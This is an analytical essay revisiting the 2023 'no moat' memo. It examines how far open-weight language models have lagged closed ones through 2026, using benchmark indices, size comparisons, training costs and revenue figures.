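A defender of the memo could reply that much of this does not address its argument. Sernau compared open models with ChatGPT, not GPT-4, and his argument was about speed, since outsiders had gone from LLaMA to Vicuna within weeks. The Next Platform took this view, saying that people could dispute how the memo compared small models with large ones but not its central idea. Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group whose work had contributed to several open models, agreed that the big companies' technical moats were eroding and thought they might have been overstated to begin with, but it expected the companies' advantages in business and resources to last.

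Open models did improve quickly, but most of the improvement on the chart was of a kind that soon levels off. Zheng and colleagues trained one 7B version of Vicuna on just 3,000 conversations, and its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95. Training on 77 times as many tokens brought it only to 6.00. In the Berkeley study, too, the crowd workers' ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added imitation data. A base model has to learn to respond like a chatbot only once, so the progress of those few weeks was a poor guide to how quickly open models would gain knowledge or improve at mathematics. Those gains would take better base models, and Sernau gave little evidence about how soon those would arrive.

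The omission of GPT-4 is a larger problem, because Sernau's title extended his claim to OpenAI. OpenAI charged for GPT-4 but let anyone chat with GPT-3.5 for free, so an open model that matched GPT-3.5 would save most users no money. Developers did pay to use GPT-3.5 in their own products, and OpenAI could lose their business to such a model. But Sernau's argument that people won't pay when a free alternative is comparable applies to the best product a company sells, and no open model was comparable to GPT-4.

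According to Latent Space, Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI and a prominent supporter of open models, expected closed models always to outperform open ones because closed companies could build on open work. If he was right, rapid progress outside those companies would improve both open and closed models.

A lead of this kind is a moat only if it lasts. In a later Hacker News discussion, *Why is GPT4 better than the other major LLMs?*, takinola considered GPT-4 "an order of magnitude better" than Google's and Anthropic's models and wondered why such well-funded companies had not caught up, but wrote only that OpenAI seemed to have a moat "for now". One person replied that GPT-4 was better but not ten times better. Another had tried a dozen downloadable models on a project and found that none could help, while GPT-4 was accurate.

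## Have open models caught up since 2023?

Open models passed the original GPT-4 in 2024, and by early 2026 a model small enough for a home computer had passed it too. The best closed models have stayed ahead. They led by about three months on one broad index in December 2026, and by six months or more on several other tests that year.

### What people predicted in May 2023

Sernau expected open models to overtake OpenAI unless it changed its stance, while Mostaque expected closed companies to stay ahead by building on open work. According to Latent Space, Mostaque thought a company could have a moat, such as unique usage data, talent or a business model.

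Lambert agreed with Sernau that the models themselves were not a moat, but he argued in Interconnects that companies with regular users had one in their data and their users' habits. His rule of thumb was that training a chatbot on people's preferences took at least 100,000 comparisons between answers. He thought only about half of the publicly shared ChatGPT prompts were useful, while OpenAI and Google received new prompts every day. He also thought the average user would not switch to another product unless it was about ten times better.

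### Reaching GPT-4

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released sixteen months after GPT-4, was probably the first open model to match it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the firm that published the memo, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) averaged each model's scores on four tests, covering school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, the leading open model of summer 2023, scored 39.9 out of 100, compared with 75.7 for a closed model. Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 in July 2024. They call the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo in one passage and seem to call it GPT-4 in another, so their figures alone don't show when an open model matched GPT-4.

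A second index gives a similar result. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open model's release a public closed model first reached the same score. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, which matches OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That would mean no earlier version of GPT-4 had matched Llama's score, although Raschka's chart begins that same month and may leave out older models.

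By December 2024, open models had almost certainly caught up with the original GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, scored 94.1 on the four tests, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 and the original GPT-4 scores 126.0.

Other companies had caught up with OpenAI sooner. Lambert's *Model commoditization and product moats* (Interconnects, early 2024) places closed models from Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Inflection in GPT-4's class. So GPT-4's lead, which had looked like a moat in 2023, lasted about a year.

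### The lag in 2026

On 3 December 2026, the leading public model on Raschka's index was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

The lag for Kimi had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. The lag grows by a day every day between open releases, so the result depends partly on when it is measured. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a mid-year blog post, half-seriously extended a trend line on a single benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December.

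Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day in a period. It found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, slightly more than the three months it found in October 2025. Its method favors open models in two ways. First, it counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is better in more than 95% of resampled datasets. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag rises to six months. Second, it measures the lag from the last day on which the open model would have matched the best closed model. Under that rule, an open model that had passed GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4 would have been only four months behind in July 2023, because GPT-3.5 was the best closed model until GPT-4 came out in March.

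The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro that April and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models only two months old. CAISI estimated a capability $\theta$ for each model and a difficulty $\delta$ for each task, so that the chance of success is

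$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI then converted capability to points, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are $10^{460/400} \approx 14$ times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were almost level in mathematics, where both scored at least 96% on all three tests. The gap came from other tests, such as PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite programs in another language. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on it and DeepSeek 44%. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look weak.

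### Why the estimates differ

Several groups measured GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, and their results range from about two months to seven. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered mathematics, science, software and cybersecurity, and also quotes Z.ai's own description of the model. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

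| Measure | Comparable closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's description | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The lag tends to be longer on private tests and long tasks. Developers can train a model on problems that resemble a public benchmark, and Epoch AI thinks open developers do this more aggressively than closed ones, which would make its estimate of the lag too low. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they preferred Fable for their daily work.

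The lag also varies by task. Kimi K3 beat the leading closed models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But on a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most other open models under 10%, according to a survey by the model-sharing site Hugging Face reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

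All these comparisons use models that the public can try. Companies that build closed models sometimes hold back their best ones, so the gap between those and the best open models is probably larger than the gap measured here. Delays before release are not new, though, and Cloutier and colleagues put GPT-4's at 218 days.

It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took half as long to catch up in each successive period, with 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and then about five months to match Claude Opus 4.5. That trend rests on three periods, and they chose the tests for each one separately. Raschka's lag for DeepSeek-R1, 130 days, counts back to the day OpenAI released o1-preview, so on his index open models matched o1-preview in half the time that Cloutier and colleagues found. His lags for individual releases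 since 2024 rise and fall with no clear trend.

Gaps measured in months are also hard to compare when progress speeds up, because each month then covers more progress. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind, fewer than before, but added that "the months are denser now." The average gap on Epoch AI's index was 7 points in the 2025 study and 8 in the 2026 study, which is no sign of convergence.

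### Capability for a given size

Sernau's claim about size has aged much better. Epoch AI's index includes several small open models that can be set beside the original GPT-4.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | undisclosed | 126.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | July 2023 | 13B | 105.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70B | 113.1 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7B | 111.4 |
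| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 9B | 119.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | February 2026 | 35B (3B active) | 144.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | undisclosed | 146.2 |

Mistral 7B came within two points of a model ten times its size after two months. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of an open 35B model, is 18.9 points above the original GPT-4. For comparison, Epoch AI likens a gap of 8 points to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At four bits per parameter, 35 billion parameters take up

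$$35 \times 10^9 \times 0.5 \text{ bytes} = 17.5 \text{ GB}$$

which fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Storing the parameters that coarsely may cost a little accuracy. The model may also know fewer obscure facts than GPT-4, since recall of those depends on the total number of parameters, as Li found.

Much of this improvement came from the method Meta had used for LLaMA, training small models on more text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open models roughly tripled each year from 2022. By 2025 it had reached about 400 tokens per parameter, up from 77 for LLaMA-13B and about 20 times the ratio DeepMind had recommended. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less before.

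The best small models are still well behind the best large ones. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the top model that could run on a single GPU was 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the top model that could run on a single server was 10 points below. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

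None of this shows that open models are better than closed models of the same size. GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model in that series, came a month after Qwen 3.5 Flash and scored 1.3 points higher, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenAI doesn't publish nano's size, so price is the nearest substitute. CAISI compared the prices of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less than mini's to 41% more.

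Price is a poor guide to a model's size, so the open model's modest apparent advantage may not hold pound for pound. Price reflects the seller's profit or loss and the efficiency of its computers, and the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. A model's price can also change while its size stays the same. Mozilla notes that DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3 and 4.6 times in August 2026.

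### Who makes the open models

Sernau expected many people making cheap updates to small models to make faster progress than companies with giant ones. Instead, the leading open models are enormous, and well-funded companies train them from scratch. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, five times as many as PaLM and over 200 times as many as Vicuna-13B. Moonshot's backers include Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan, as Gordon (2026) reported, and Z.ai is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

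Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, 74 times as many as LLaMA-13B. Training LLaMA-13B cost about $340,000 at 2023 prices, so Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $25 million at the same rate. Newer chips probably made it cheaper, but salaries and failed experiments would add a lot. The same calculation gives about $92 million for GPT-4, close to the $100 million that Lambert suggested for a model of that class. Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than the original GPT-4, so the cost of training a model to a given level of capability has fallen steeply, though it is still far beyond one person with a laptop.

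Giant models did not slow the closed companies down, contrary to what Sernau expected. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the most recent period, compared with every 213 days in the period that began with ChatGPT.

Volunteers and small firms still adapt open models in great numbers. Hugging Face counts more than 170,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. This supports what Sernau wrote about customization, but the variants depend on Alibaba continuing to publish base models, and it already keeps some of its stronger Qwen models closed. Meta, which Sernau considered the clear winner from open models, did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, released in April 2026. It later published the weights of a smaller model.

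Open developers also use distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of closed ones, as Vicuna's makers did. thezvi called Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought it was further behind in its base training than in the later stages. Nobody outside the companies can measure how much distillation contributes, because the companies don't publish enough about their data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included all the training data information required by the standard definition of open source.

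Closed models have stayed ahead, as Mostaque forecast, but his reason for the forecast has held up less well. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed company makes an advance and open developers then work out how to copy it.

### Gemma and gpt-oss

Sernau urged Google to publish the weights of some small models, and both Google and OpenAI eventually did. Google's Gemma series includes the 9B model in the table above and a 31B model from April 2026. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, in versions of about 20 and 120 billion parameters. There is no evidence that the memo influenced either company.

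Both kept their best models closed. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index against 140.8 for the larger gpt-oss model. This partial change of stance makes Sernau's prediction harder to judge. But OpenAI had gone more than two years without releasing a comparable open model, and no open rival had overtaken it by then.

### Did anyone keep a moat?

People still cite the memo whenever a company catches up. Lambert complained in 2024 that they did so each time another model matched GPT-4, even though he considered the argument debunked, and Quartz brought it up again in connection with DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis, which published the memo, disagreed with it in 2023 but has since moved some way towards it. Cloutier and colleagues, who include Dylan Patel, now write that "nothing stays secret forever." They mention the fear that cheap open models will destroy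 closed companies' profits, but they think their findings are less bad for those companies than they first appear.

Closed companies have earned more so far. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026, most of it added after the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. Even if that doubled again in 2026, as it had every year since 2022, Anthropic's would be about 300 times as large. Investors evidently expect open models to earn more in future, since they valued Z.ai at about $65 billion in July. Moonshot has also kept some commercial protection, as Kimi K3's licence requires certain companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

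On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open, measured by tokens. But OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch easily between models, and its figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

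Lambert was right that a product can hold customers when its model has close rivals. Cloutier and colleagues gave Claude Code as one reason for preferring Fable. But habit held customers less well than he suggested, since Anthropic won much of its business after OpenAI already had the best-known chatbot.

Alessio Fanelli, a host of Latent Space's 2023 discussion, proposed another moat, the computers needed to run models for large numbers of people. Mozilla's survey gives him some support. The obstacle to using open models that developers named most often was the cost of infrastructure (27%), and only 17% said the models weren't good enough.
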